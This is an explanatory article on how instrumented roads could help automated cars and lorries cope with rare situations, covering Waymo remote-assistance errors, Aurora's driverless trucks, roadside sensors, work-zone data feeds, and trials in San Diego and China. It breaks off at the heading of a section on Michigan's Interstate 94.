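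The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The car had done the hard part by stopping and recognising that it needed help. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the assistant had time to look because the car was stationary. The NTSB hasn't said why the assistant got it wrong. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

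The case also exposes a weakness in the companies' account. A car can check advice that a lane is open by looking for obstacles in it. But if the car requests help because it can't tell whether a bus's signals are on, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

Koopman describes a similar mistake in San Francisco, where an assistant told a Waymo that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and collided with a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously injured.

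#### Who is driving?

In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey called this unacceptable, partly because of the communication delay over that distance. But delay doesn't explain the wrong answer in the Austin case, because the assistant was in Michigan and the car was stationary.

Companies told Markey in letters that the computer remains responsible for the driving. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman calls this "really problematic" where it implies that the assistants have no responsibility for safety. He divides their work into six roles: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. The assistant in Austin was a decider. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a pupil on foot, causing minor injuries, an assistant called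 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. This assistant's role was closer to that of a responder.

Both sides can be right about the facts, because they define driving differently. By SAE International's definitions, an assistant who only answers questions isn't driving. Koopman's test is whether a person's mistake can directly cause a crash, and by that test the assistant in San Francisco was a driver. His test is more useful for judging safety, because under it a company has to count its assistants' errors in the car's error rate.

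Waymo's cars in California stop for remote assistance about once every 200 miles. If every car in the United States did the same, the country's 3 trillion miles of driving a year would produce 15 billion stops. At one minute each, handling them would take about 125,000 people working full time. That is a large but not impossible number, and it would fall as the cars improved. But even one mistake per million answers would mean 15,000 mistakes a year.

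Koopman also notes that the more cautiously a company programs its cars to ask for help, the larger the surge of requests in an emergency. Requiring a second assistant to confirm every answer that lets a car pass a school bus might have prevented the error in Austin, but requiring the same at every dark traffic light would have lengthened the queue of requests during San Francisco's power cut.

### Driving only where the car is ready

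A company can avoid many rare situations by narrowing the operational design domain. The company starts with a few routes in good conditions, tests the car in one new condition at a time, and adds each condition when the results are good enough. A lorry that drives between the same two depots every day uses the same ramps each time and has to handle far fewer kinds of situation than a taxi.

This makes the service safer by giving up level 5, at least for now. It also works only for conditions that somebody can name. A company can exclude heavy rain, because rain is easy to describe and fairly easy to forecast, but not situations it hasn't thought of. A traffic break or a spilled load can happen on a dry afternoon on a familiar road.

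Driverless lorries are the best evidence of how far this method can go. The Pittsburgh company Aurora began running lorries without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 and added night driving that August. In late 2025, it was still testing them in rain and heavy wind, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. By July 2026, it offered ten routes, counting each direction separately, which linked cities in Texas and reached Phoenix. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that the company planned to have 200 driverless lorries by the end of the year. Aurora's lorries travel on ordinary Interstates and use onboard sensors with a range of up to a kilometre.

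These lorries complicate the case for instrumented roads, because the proposal is to equip the Interstates first. If a lorry can already drive from Dallas to Houston without help from the road, the equipment is only worth installing for what it adds, such as warnings of closed lanes or the ability to keep going in snow. Aurora's routes in Texas and Arizona provide little evidence of how well its lorries cope with snow.

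The safety record is also short. Aurora's lorries had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. Kalra and Paddock's easiest test requires 1.6 million miles without a reported crash of any kind. Somebody was probably in the cab for most of the 440,000 miles, because the lorries' manufacturer, Paccar, asked Aurora to put an observer back on board a couple of weeks after the launch. Trucking Dive reports that the request was due to concern about prototype parts, not the driving. Paccar's chief executive said in July 2026 that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous lorries, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

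Aurora's newer lorries, built by another manufacturer, don't need an observer, but they still need human help when something goes wrong, such as a burst tyre. The lorry pulls over, and Aurora sends somebody to deal with the problem. On longer routes, a roadside assistance specialist sometimes rides in the back seat. Aurora says this person is there for breakdowns and does not watch the driving.

Other companies are close behind. Kodiak already runs driverless lorries off public highways, and said in September that it had completed 93% of the *safety case* for long-haul driving. A safety case is the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year. In August, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous lorries.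 *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed.

Cars supervised by a person face a wider range of roads. Koopman writes that no car handled a drive across the country until early 2026. That was an achievement, and the car did it without special equipment along the road. But a single success doesn't show how often a car would need help. A system that needed a person to take over once every 1,000 miles, on average, would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing a 3,000-mile trip without help, so a few dozen attempts would probably produce at least one success.

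## How an instrumented road would help a car drive

Waymo's taxis and Aurora's lorries drive on roads built for human drivers, who need little more than paint, signs and signals. Equipment on the road could give an automated car more help, in four layers, each more ambitious than the last.

| Layer | Equipment | What the car receives | What the car still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | Paint, magnets, studs with radio chips | The position of the lane | Everything except finding the lane |
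| Messages | Data feeds, transmitters at signals and work zones | Signal colours, closures, speed limits | Detects and avoids other road users and objects |
| Shared sensing | Cameras, radar and lidar on poles, with a computer | A list of detected objects | Decides how to respond |
| Guidance | The same, plus planning software | A path to follow | Steers, brakes and makes emergency stops |

European road operators have a similar scale for whole roads, which *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) reproduces from an EU project called Inframix. It runs from E, for a conventional road, to A, for a road that can guide vehicles using live information about their movements.

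### Markers a car can follow

Lane lines already guide cars that have cameras. In *Highway Readiness Assessment for SAE Levels of Automation and V2X Notification*, Italiano, Marino and colleagues (2026) asked 17 specialists how much automated driving would suffer if each feature of a motorway were missing or in poor condition. The answers ran from 0 (little effect) to 2 (strong effect). For driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, the specialists rated the condition and visibility of lane lines highest. For levels 3 and 4, they rated almost every feature higher than they had for levels 1 and 2, and the score for a detailed stored map rose from 0.9 to 1.7.

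Painted lane markings fade and disappear under snow. Magnets set into the road avoid both problems, because a sensor under the car can measure their field through snow and work out how far the car is from the middle of the lane. *A Taxonomy for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Ambient Road Infrastructure* (2023) mentions the PATH project, in which closely spaced cars followed magnets along a freeway.

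A newer idea is to put radio chips in the reflective studs that many roads already have. For *Automated Lane Centering* (2024), a team from Western Michigan University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built studs, each with a small computer board, battery and antenna. Each stud broadcast its latitude, longitude and altitude, along with the speed limit. The car's software joined the positions into a line and steered along it.

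The car could detect a stud from up to 340 metres away. The team compared the studs with a Mobileye camera kit, which lost the lane lines on bends with a radius under about 62 metres. On the most sharply curved route, the camera found the lines on both sides for only 6.7% of the distance, while the studs gave the car a usable path on every route.

A bend that tight suits a speed of about 30 mph, so on a motorway it would be a loop ramp, not part of the main carriageway. The team also tested only in clear, sunny weather, to give the camera a fair chance, so there are no results for snow. The car needed satellite receivers accurate to about 2 centimetres to locate itself relative to the studs. With the same receivers and a stored map of the same coordinates, it could have followed the line without any studs. Magnets don't have this weakness, because the car measures its distance from them directly.

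All of these markers show where the lane normally runs. If a road crew moves traffic across the old lane lines, the magnets and studs will still mark the old lane until somebody moves or reprograms them. On a flooded road, they would keep the car in its lane but would not show how deep the water is.

### Messages about signals and closed lanes

A transmitter at a junction can broadcast the colour of each traffic light and the time until it changes. A car could then receive the colour even when a tall lorry blocks its view of the light. The Waymo in San Francisco whose remote assistant mistook a red light for a green one could have checked the assistant's answer against the broadcast and rejected it.

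For closed lanes, much of this layer already exists. A *work-zone data feed* is a regularly updated file that lists roadworks in a standard format. The U.S. Department of Transportation backed the format, called the Work Zone Data Exchange, to bring work-zone information into vehicles for automated driving systems and human drivers. In 2024, the American associations of state highway officials (AASHTO), transport engineers (ITE) and electrical manufacturers (NEMA) made it a formal standard in their *Connected Work Zones Implementation Guide and Standard v01.00*. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's fact sheet *Connected Corridors*, 35 states now publish feeds in either the original format or the 2024 standard.

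A feed can give the location and schedule of each work zone, the closed lanes, any change in the speed limit and whether workers are present. It can also cover moving operations, such as mowing or painting lines. The feed could alert a car several miles away to a lane that a crew closed an hour ago, in time for the car to change lanes gradually or take another exit.

#### How fresh is the information?

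*Connected Work Zone Implementation Guide and Standard v01.00 Validation Report* (Insignares and Gonzales, January 2026) describes how several organisations produce their feeds. At Caltrans, California's transport department, the process may start when somebody enters a closure into the Lane Closure System. After the closure is approved, software converts it into the standard format.

Lanes don't always close and reopen as planned, though. Rain may delay a crew, or the crew may finish early. AASHTO, ITE and NEMA call knowledge of planned work "generally unreliable" and say it isn't timely enough for safety applications. Colorado's transport department therefore adds live data from roadwork equipment, such as the illuminated arrow boards that direct traffic out of a closed lane and the trucks that carry crash cushions.

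The standard also relies on *polling*, in which one computer repeatedly requests the complete file from another. The guide compares this to a customer who collects a 500-page binder of Florida's work zones every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A new closure could take up to five minutes to reach the customer, and a car at 65 mph covers more than five miles in that time. Colorado has asked for a way to request only the changes, or only the zones near a particular place, and for a connection that sends each change as it happens.

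Insignares and Gonzales report on tests of two feeds, one from Colorado and one from Ver-Mac, which makes connected work-zone equipment. Both met all the mandatory requirements. But the tests only checked the file against the standard's format, not against the cones on the road, so a feed that put every closure a mile from its true position could still have passed.

Of the six organisations that answered the survey, only Caltrans used roadside units for its work-zone data. A car can receive a feed over the ordinary mobile network, so much of the benefit of knowing about closed lanes could come from recording closures promptly and accurately, without roadside transmitters.

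#### What a message cannot fix

A message about a closure can make up for a car's failure to recognise it, but it doesn't correct a planner that gives too much weight to avoiding other hazards, as Waymo's may have done. Such a planner might drive between the cones even if a feed had listed the closure.

Messages from the road would also give a car little help with hand signals. A transmitter could alert the car that an officer is directing traffic at the next junction, but the car would still have to interpret the officer's gestures and remember them when a bus blocks its view.

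Some messages would only warn a car that it may not be able to cope. Italiano and colleagues propose giving each 100-metre segment of motorway a score for how well it suits automated driving:

score = 100 × Σ(*w*·*v*) / Σ(2*w*)

Here *v* is the condition of one feature, such as the lane lines, on a scale from 0 to 2, and *w* is the weight the specialists gave that feature. A roadside unit would broadcast the levels of automation for which the segment scored at least 66. The team tried this on 24 kilometres of motorway in northern Italy, and most segments qualified for level 4. When the team modelled roadworks between kilometres 11 and 17, several segments fell below 66, so the unit would have broadcast no level for them.

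This would help a level 4 car to slow down or leave the motorway before it reached the limits of its operational design domain. It would not help the car drive through the roadworks, which a level 5 car would have to do. The threshold is just the point where the top third of the scale begins, and the team has not yet calibrated it against how well real cars perform.

### Cameras, radar and lidar on poles

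Roadside sensors can detect things that a car cannot see. *Optimal Placement of Roadside Infrastructure Sensors towards Safer Autonomous Vehicle Deployments* (Vijay, Cherian and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of city junctions and curved roads, where something blocks the car's view. The paper treats the sensors as a solution for selected places, because they are expensive to buy, install and maintain.

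*Designing a Roadside Sensor Infrastructure to Support Automated Driving* (2019) describes a continuous version, with sensors at fixed intervals along one side of the road. A nearby computer collects their detections and broadcasts the result to the car. In practice, the equipment may be patchier. At one test bed in *VALISENS* (2025), only three of the eleven masts in the western part can exchange messages with vehicles.

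The roadside computer usually sends a short list of objects instead of video. Each entry might give an object's type, size, position, speed and direction, along with the time of the measurement and an estimate of the error. The car can then add a hidden cyclist to its picture of the scene and predict where the cyclist will go.

#### From detection to braking

Suppose a car is following a lorry at 70 mph, and another car has broken down in their lane. The lorry driver swerves into the next lane at the last moment, and the broken-down car comes into view 70 metres ahead. A sensor on a pole has already detected it. The table gives invented but plausible times for each step of the message's path from the pole to the brakes. At 70 mph, a car travels about 3 metres every 100 milliseconds.

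| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The roadside lidar completes a scan | 100 ms | 3 m |
| The roadside computer finds an object and classifies it | 50 ms | 2 m |
| Two more scans confirm that it is real and stationary | 200 ms | 6 m |
| The computer adds it to the next broadcast and sends it | 100 ms | 3 m |
| The car checks the message and places the object on its map | 50 ms | 2 m |
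| The car plans a response | 150 ms | 5 m |
| The brakes reach full force | 200 ms | 6 m |
| **Total** | **850 ms** | **27 m** |

Firm braking from 70 mph takes about another 82 metres, for a total of about 109 metres. If the message reaches the car 300 metres from the obstacle, the car can stop with plenty of room. Without the message, it has only 70 metres to stop. Even if its sensors, planner and brakes take just 500 milliseconds to respond, it will hit the broken-down car at about 40 mph unless it can steer around it.

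The delay matters little if the car broke down a minute ago, because the roadside computer finished its part of the work long before the lorry arrived. Delay is more serious when something happens suddenly, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. But if a vehicle has a clear view of the pedestrian, its own sensors will be quicker than the message, by about 350 milliseconds in this example. Roadside sensors therefore help mainly when something blocks the vehicle's view.

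When something blocks a car's view on a motorway, it is usually other traffic. Engineers design motorway bends so that drivers can normally see far enough ahead to stop. Blind bends are common on country roads, which will probably be the last to get sensors.

#### Who interprets the strange object?

A camera on a pole can see an object around a bend, but software still has to identify it. If the roadside computer was trained on the same kind of data as the car, it may also mistake an empty bag for something solid, and it could then send that error to every car on that stretch of road. The view from a pole also doesn't make it easier to distinguish a worker holding a loose stop sign from a pedestrian leaning on a fixed one.

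A fixed sensor has the advantage of watching the same stretch of road every day, so its software can detect a new object even if it can't identify it. The sensor can also record how human drivers respond, and if 20 of them have driven over the bag, it is probably harmless. A person in a control room could look at the object once and send instructions to every approaching car, before any of them had to stop and request help. These methods only work if the object stays in view for a while, so they would not help with a dog that runs into the road.

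The car also needs to know whether an empty list means that the road is clear, that the sensor missed something or that the sensor has failed. *Designing a Roadside Sensor Infrastructure to Support Automated Driving* treats missed objects as far more dangerous than false alarms. A car can guard against missed objects by using the list only to add hazards to those its own sensors detect. But it then has to keep those sensors, so the road saves it very little equipment.

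### Handing the driving to the road

Gopalswamy and Rathinam (2018), two engineers at Texas A&M University, went further in *Infrastructure Enabled Autonomy* and proposed that the road should do most of the sensing. They worried less about rare situations than about responsibility. A carmaker that sells a self-driving car becomes responsible for how the car sees and decides, as well as for its engine and brakes, and they thought this burden might slow the arrival of automated cars.

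Their system would operate on special corridors, mainly busy commuter routes, and has three main parts:

- *Sensor packs* on roadside units combine cameras, lidar and radar with a computer. They know exactly where they are, because they don't move, and they build up a picture of everything on the road.
- A *connector* in each car, supplied by another company, receives this picture, decides what the car should do and sends the commands.
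- The car's own *drive-by-wire* system, which controls steering, power and brakes electronically, carries out the commands.

The packs work like mobile phone masts. Each one covers a short stretch of road, and the connector registers with the next pack as the car moves along. Neighbouring packs exchange data over a fast link such as optical fibre, and a remote data centre helps with the heaviest calculations. Sensing is shared, but the connector inside the car chooses the manoeuvres, so roadside computers don't plan every path.

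A person drives to the corridor and can let the system take over there for a fee based on use, as on a toll road. At the end of the corridor, the driver takes the wheel again. If the driver isn't alert enough, the car parks in a designated space. In the most extreme version, the car has no sensors beyond those on ordinary cars, so it could not drive itself anywhere else.

In a follow-up at the same university, *Vision Based Vehicle Localization for Infrastructure Enabled Autonomy*, Ravipati (2019) used roadside cameras to work out a car's position so that it could follow a set path. One practical difficulty is that tall masts sway, and the cameras were to be 25 to 30 metres up. If a camera 25 metres up is watching a point 50 metres along the road, a one-degree tilt shifts the car's apparent position by about 2.2 metres, more than half the width of a lane. Ravipati dealt with this partly by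 measuring the car's distance from the lane lines in the same image, since the lines appear to move with the car. The system also used satellite positioning and motion sensors in the car, and produced 50 position estimates a second.

#### Dividing the blame

Gopalswamy and Rathinam also offer a way to calculate how much responsibility each party would have. The carmaker is responsible for drive-by-wire, the road operator for sensing and the connector's supplier for decisions. In their example, these components are at fault with independent probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The outcome is worse when more components are at fault, and those at fault share the blame equally.

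Take an accident in which exactly two components are at fault. There are three possible pairs:

- Drive-by-wire and sensing: 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.0035
- Drive-by-wire and decisions: 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0135
- Sensing and decisions: 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0285

Assigning drive-by-wire half the blame in the first two cases gives it (0.0035 + 0.0135)/2 = 0.0085, or about 19% of the total of 0.0455. The same calculation gives 35% for sensing and 46% for decisions. A carmaker that supplied everything would bear all the blame, so supplying only drive-by-wire would cut its share by about four fifths.

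They work out only this case, but the same formula gives the others:

| Components at fault | Carmaker | Road operator | Connector's supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 19% | 72% |
| Two | 19% | 35% | 46% |
| Three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In this model, the carmaker's share is largest in the worst accidents, the ones it would most want to avoid paying for.

Dividing the blame this way doesn't make anyone safer. The chance that at least one component is at fault is 40% whether one company supplies all three or three companies supply one each. Safety improves only if the road's sensors are better than the car's. If they cut the chance of a sensing fault from 0.1 to 0.05, the chance of a two-fault accident would fall by a third, from 0.0455 to about 0.030. The carmaker's share of the blame would then rise to 26% even though it would be blamed for slightly fewer accidents, so a share of the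 blame is a poor measure of whether the system is working.

The assumption that faults are independent is also doubtful. If a pedestrian is missing from the list a connector receives, the connector is more likely to make a bad decision, and it would be hard to assign the fault.

Gopalswamy and Rathinam end with questions they could not answer. They ask whether companies would accept the split, whether carmakers would agree on a common standard or give up the data their own cars could collect, and whether anyone would invest in corridors that cross many local jurisdictions. They also raise the risk of cyberattack. Finally, they ask whether the system would be better than cars that drive themselves.

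Since then, part of the division of work proposed in 2018 has come about without instrumented roads. Waymo and Aurora put their driving systems into vehicles that other manufacturers build, so the vehicle maker no longer has to supply the sensing and the decisions. The two companies do both jobs themselves, without a road operator taking responsibility for the sensing. This removes much of the reason for the proposal, but a roadside sensor could still detect what a lorry hides from the car.

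### Where guidance already works

Some car factories already use the fullest layer, in which the cars need no self-driving hardware of their own. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) describes a system from Embotech that moves vehicles without drivers at four BMW plants in Europe. Lidar sensors on the ceiling locate each car to within centimetres. A central computer plans the car's path and sends it a 150-byte instruction ten times a second, which is less data than a phone call uses. Volkswagen's logistics operation in Emden, Germany, has used a similar system from Unikie to guide cars through narrow lanes and into tight parking bays.

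This is good evidence that a computer outside a car can drive it, but much weaker evidence that it could do so on a motorway, because most of the situations that make driving hard don't occur in factories. The owner decides which vehicles enter, and the computer already has data on where each one is going. There is no snow, sensors can cover the whole floor, and the radio network is private.

Pandey and colleagues show that the demands grow quickly when these conditions change. They analysed a planned system for parcel depots, where delivery vans would drive themselves between washing, charging and loading. They used the car industry's safety standard, which rates a requirement by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily somebody could prevent the harm. The lowest rating, "QM", means that normal quality control is enough, and the levels above it run from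 A to D, the strictest.

| Requirement | Under 10 mph, restricted access | 10–25 mph, restricted access | 10–25 mph, open to pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The depot's sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| An emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |
| The van detects obstacles and brakes by itself | QM | QM | B |
| The radio link is reliable | QM | QM | A |

If the speed rises by 15 mph and pedestrians are present, the depot's sensors go from the lowest rating to the second highest. A vehicle has about eight times as much kinetic energy at 70 mph as at 25 mph, and an Interstate also has thousands of vehicles that the computer doesn't control.

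Stopping is also safer in a depot than on a motorway. If a depot van loses contact with the central computer for more than three seconds, it stops and waits. Pandey and colleagues chose three seconds on the basis that a van at 15 mph would travel 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own sensors. It would actually travel about 20 metres, so the limit should be nearer one and a half seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 94 metres in three seconds, and it becomes a hazard if it then stops in its lane. A car guided along a motorway would therefore need sensors and software good enough to reach the shoulder without help, and these would also let it do much of the driving itself.

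### Can a car that needs the road be level 5?

Italiano and colleagues leave level 5 out of their motorway scores because they take it to mean driving in all conditions "without reliance on infrastructure support". By this definition, a car that needs an instrumented road can be at most level 4, because that need is an operating limit.

Their wording is stricter than the standard, which allows a level 5 car to depend on a map. By the same reasoning, a car that needed roadside transmitters might qualify in a country that had them on every road. The objection is about coverage, and it rules out calling such a car level 5 if only the Interstates have transmitters.

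One reply is that the levels themselves are at fault. *A Taxonomy for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Ambient Road Infrastructure* points out that a vehicle in a closed tunnel could be level 4 without being able to detect objects at all, while a level 4 taxi in a city has to avoid pedestrians. It also compares Volvo's automated lorries, designed for rural highways, with Google's early self-driving cars, designed for cities. Both were level 4, and neither could have done the other's job. The researchers therefore want the label to describe the vehicle and the road together, and they divide level 4 into five:

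| Sublevel | Road | Help from the road |
|---|---|---|
| 4-A | Dedicated track, such as the 3.9 km route used by driverless pods at Heathrow Airport | Complete |
| 4-B | Expressway | Reliable messages, clear lines and signs |
| 4-C | Well-marked city street | Signals and lines, perhaps no messages |
| 4-D | Gravel road, or one with few markings | Little or none |
| 4-E | Crowded square or street market | None |

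Ran, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Roadway Infrastructure and Collaborative Automated Driving System*, approach the same problem by classifying the roads.

The sublevels would be useful to car buyers, because "level 4" alone doesn't specify which roads a car can use. But they combine two different things, the help a road provides and the difficulty of its traffic. A busy city junction with sensors on every pole has difficult traffic and a lot of help, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the sublevels.

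The researchers' scheme leaves level 5 unchanged. Even if SAE International adopted it, a car that needed an instrumented Interstate would be 4-B. The car might drive safely through snow and never enter a closed lane, but a passenger who couldn't drive would still be stranded at the end of the Interstate unless the car could also handle the streets beyond it without relying on instrumented roads.

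## What trials of instrumented roads have shown

Governments and companies in the United States, China and Japan have tried most of this equipment on public roads, but seldom to find out whether it helps with rare situations. The American programme of the 1990s was meant to fit more cars into each lane, Chinese cities also want smoother traffic, and Japan is trying to make up for a shortage of workers.

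| Trial | Road | Equipment | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 1997 | 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 | Magnets, reflective tape, radios | 26 cars, buses and lorries |
| Chinese city pilots, since 2024 | Roads in 20 cities | More than 60,000 devices | More than 100,000 vehicles |
| Michigan, since 2024 | 3 miles of Interstate 94, with 39 planned | Cameras, radar and radios on poles | Ordinary traffic, including level 2 cars |
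| Japan, since 2025 | About 100 km of the Shin-Tomei Expressway | Sensors and transmitters for merging | Automated lorries |

### San Diego, 1997

In 1991, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway, with the goal of having an automated road or test track running by 1997. In 1994, the department formed a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California's PATH programme, and budgeted about $20 million a year for seven years. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), the consortium had three years to stage a public demonstration and seven to choose a single design for the country to develop.

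The consortium held the demonstration in August 1997 in the carpool lanes of Interstate 15, behind concrete barriers that kept out other traffic. The Federal Highway Administration's *Research & Technology Transporter* (1997) reports that 26 vehicles in seven set-ups drove nearly 20,000 kilometres. Carnegie Mellon's cars and buses relied on their own sensors and barely used the road's equipment, while two cars from Ohio State University followed radar-reflective tape and eight Buicks followed magnets.

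California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* explains how the Buicks kept to their lane. The magnets lay 4 feet apart along the middle of the lane, or 1,320 to the mile. A computer found the car's position by comparing readings from sensors under the bumpers with a stored map of the field around one magnet. The engineers also encoded information about bends and exits ahead by choosing whether each magnet's north or south pole faced up. The cars stayed within 3 inches of the centre line.

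The Buicks drove as a *platoon*, a line of vehicles that coordinate their speed by radio. They kept gaps of 6.5 metres, accurate to within 10 centimetres when cruising and 20 when speeding up or slowing down. This would have been difficult with radar alone. If the car in front brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by only 10 centimetres in the first fifth of a second, which looks like ordinary variation. The radio sent each car's speed and acceleration 50 times a second, so the cars behind could react to braking before the gap had noticeably changed.

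PATH calculated how many cars a lane could carry if they drove in platoons. A platoon of eight cars takes up about 86 metres, including the gaps between the cars, and PATH added 60 metres of empty road before the next platoon. At 65 mph, a lane could then carry about 5,700 cars an hour. PATH reduced this by a quarter to allow for cars entering and leaving, which left 4,300. A lane of human drivers carries about 2,000.

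The deduction of a quarter was an assumption, because the carpool lanes had no ramps between their two ends. All eight cars started and stopped together. One left the platoon, drove for a mile in the next lane and rejoined at the back, which PATH compared to a car joining from a ramp. But that car was already moving at the right speed, was not about to run out of ramp, and met no human drivers. The consortium's traffic models also left out intermediate ramps and lorries. So neither the demonstration nor the models tested an interchange, where an automated Interstate would be hardest to run.

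The Federal Highway Administration called the event a complete success, and it did succeed as a demonstration. But the cars covered only 20,000 kilometres (about 12,000 miles), which is too short a distance for a clean record to show that they were safe. Human drivers would have about 0.02 reported crashes over that distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. The Transportation Research Board noted that the consortium had designed the event "more to display, rather than assess" what the technology could do. The driver also had to intervene if a car's steering or brake motor failed, so the Buicks were below level 4 by today's definitions.

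#### Why the programme ended

The department had begun rethinking the programme in late 1996, before the demonstration, and asked for an independent review in June 1997, as Menzies recounts in *Review of National Automated Highway System Research Program*. In December, four months after the Buicks' successful drive, it announced that it would stop paying the consortium. It wanted to concentrate on products that could reach drivers sooner, such as collision warnings, and money was short because the 1991 law that funded the research had expired.

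The Transportation Research Board's reviewers agreed with the decision. They thought seven years was too short to settle on a national design, and that the consortium could not objectively evaluate automated highways while also promoting them. The consortium also made decisions by consensus, which made it slow to respond when its budget shrank or its research suggested a different direction.

In the consortium's models, automated cars that shared lanes with human drivers added little capacity, so the large gains required dedicated lanes. The consortium estimated that these lanes would cost about as much as carpool lanes, and they would also need separate ramps. State and local officials doubted they could justify the expense for fully automated cars alone. Carmakers and insurers worried about who would be liable for crashes, and environmentalists thought more capacity would lead to more driving.

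The magnets worked, and the programme ended for other reasons. But this success is weak support for using instrumented roads to deal with rare situations, because the barriers kept most of those situations out of the test. The magnets also would not have helped a Buick respond to a mattress in its lane.

### Roadside sensing in China

In May 2021, Baidu and Tsinghua University announced Apollo Air, which used roadside equipment for far more than lane position. Baidu claimed it was the first technology to make level 4 driving possible on open public roads with roadside sensing (Butcher, 2021). The company also said that cars could drive without on-board cameras, radar or lidar, and that the team had tested the system with level 4 vehicles (Caixin Global, 2021).

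If Baidu's claim is right, sensors on poles can give a car enough information about traffic to drive, at least on the test roads. That doesn't show they would be adequate in the worst conditions of the year. Baidu was also describing its own product, and a successful drive doesn't establish a failure rate. Baidu has since begun expanding into places such as London and Hong Kong, so it needs cars that can drive where nobody has installed its sensors.

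#### The 20 pilot cities

The Chinese government is also backing a much larger programme, which it calls "vehicle-road-cloud integration". Roadside devices collect data on traffic and signals, and computers in a data centre combine it and send information to cars and traffic managers. 郭 (2026) reports in *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点* that the 20 pilot cities had installed more than 60,000 devices and served more than 100,000 vehicles by July 2026.

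Roadside equipment covered about 32,000 kilometres of road in July 2026, according to *车路云一体化”产业链初成 比亚迪、小米、丰田等22家车企入局* (张, 2026). If the 60,000 devices are on those same roads, there are about two per kilometre.

The year-end trade review *2025车路云一体化年终总结* (拾元, 2025) quotes Yang Lei, whose company works on the system in Wuxi, near Shanghai, as saying that it covers 5,000 kilometres of road with 6,253 sets of equipment, or about one every 800 metres. The city has also connected the traffic lights at more than 4,000 junctions, so much of the equipment is probably at junctions. A car could learn the colour of the next light almost anywhere in Wuxi, but on many stretches of covered road between junctions, no roadside sensor would detect a fallen ladder.

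Beijing's test zone is more densely equipped. 北京市经济和信息化局's *车路云一体化路侧智能基础设施 第5部分*, which explains a local maintenance standard, says that the zone's second stage equipped 304 junctions in 60 square kilometres, about five per square kilometre. The zone has since grown to 600 square kilometres.

Some of the reported benefits have little to do with automated driving. Yang says that Wuxi's roads can carry 17% more traffic at peak times and that congestion on the main sections is 12 minutes shorter. Better-timed signals could produce both improvements for drivers of ordinary cars. Other services are more relevant to rare situations. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, uses its system to plan routes around temporary roadworks, which could keep a car away from the kind of closure that Waymo's cars drove into.

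Xinhua's *China cultivates robust ecosystem for intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) gives a national total of more than 220 million kilometres of test driving. That is about 137 million miles, roughly half of Waymo's driverless total by June 2026, but it covers connected and automated vehicle testing in general. The total doesn't separate cars that used roadside equipment from those that didn't, so it can't be used to measure what the equipment contributed.

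#### Who uses the equipment?

Liu Jinjing, a director of the company that runs Pingshan's system, told 拾元 that many places had built without a clear purpose and ended up with idle devices. None of the ten people interviewed, including Liu, gave a figure for how much of the equipment is idle. Some cities have slowed or paused their projects.

Wu Junxian, who manages a vehicle-data company in Shanghai, said that a medium-sized pilot costs tens of millions of yuan a year to run. At 30 million yuan for 300 junctions, for example, each junction would cost 100,000 yuan a year (about $14,000), excluding equipment. Wu added that the economic benefits were hard to measure and that carmakers were reluctant to subscribe. Bork's *Connected Driving is an Expensive Vision* had already reported little enthusiasm among carmakers about a month after the pilots began.

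The figure of 100,000 vehicles may also overstate how widely cars use the network. Wu said in December 2025 that contracts with two companies in Shanghai already covered more than 100,000 connected vehicles. Seven months later, officials gave the same round number for all 20 cities. Either Shanghai accounts for most of the total or the two counts use different definitions. Either way, "served" could mean only that a driver saw a dashboard countdown to a green light.

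Carmakers' interest has grown since then. Li Keqiang, an engineer at Tsinghua University and a leading advocate of the programme, said in October 2026 that 22 companies had joined, up from 15. They include BYD, Xiaomi, Nio and Toyota, and 21 of their models are in joint development tests. But the plan for 2026 is to deliver the information through apps and dashboard screens. According to Zhang, the companies intend to connect it to the cars' driving systems in 2027.

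So Chinese carmakers don't yet rely on roadside equipment for driving, even though they sell many cars with driver assistance. By July 2026, 70.5% of new passenger cars had level 2 systems, and 34.2% could follow a navigation route under the driver's supervision. 环球网 reports that an industry group aimed to have V2X equipment in more than half of new cars by the end of 2026, and at least one production model using the network's data for functions such as shared perception. If the companies keep to the 2027 timetable, they will probably miss the target for a production model.

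Li says that the programme is the next step for on-board intelligence, not a rival to it. This position is more modest than Baidu's in 2021, and probably more sensible, because a car that uses the road's data only as a supplement can still drive when the data stop.

### Michigan's Interstate 94

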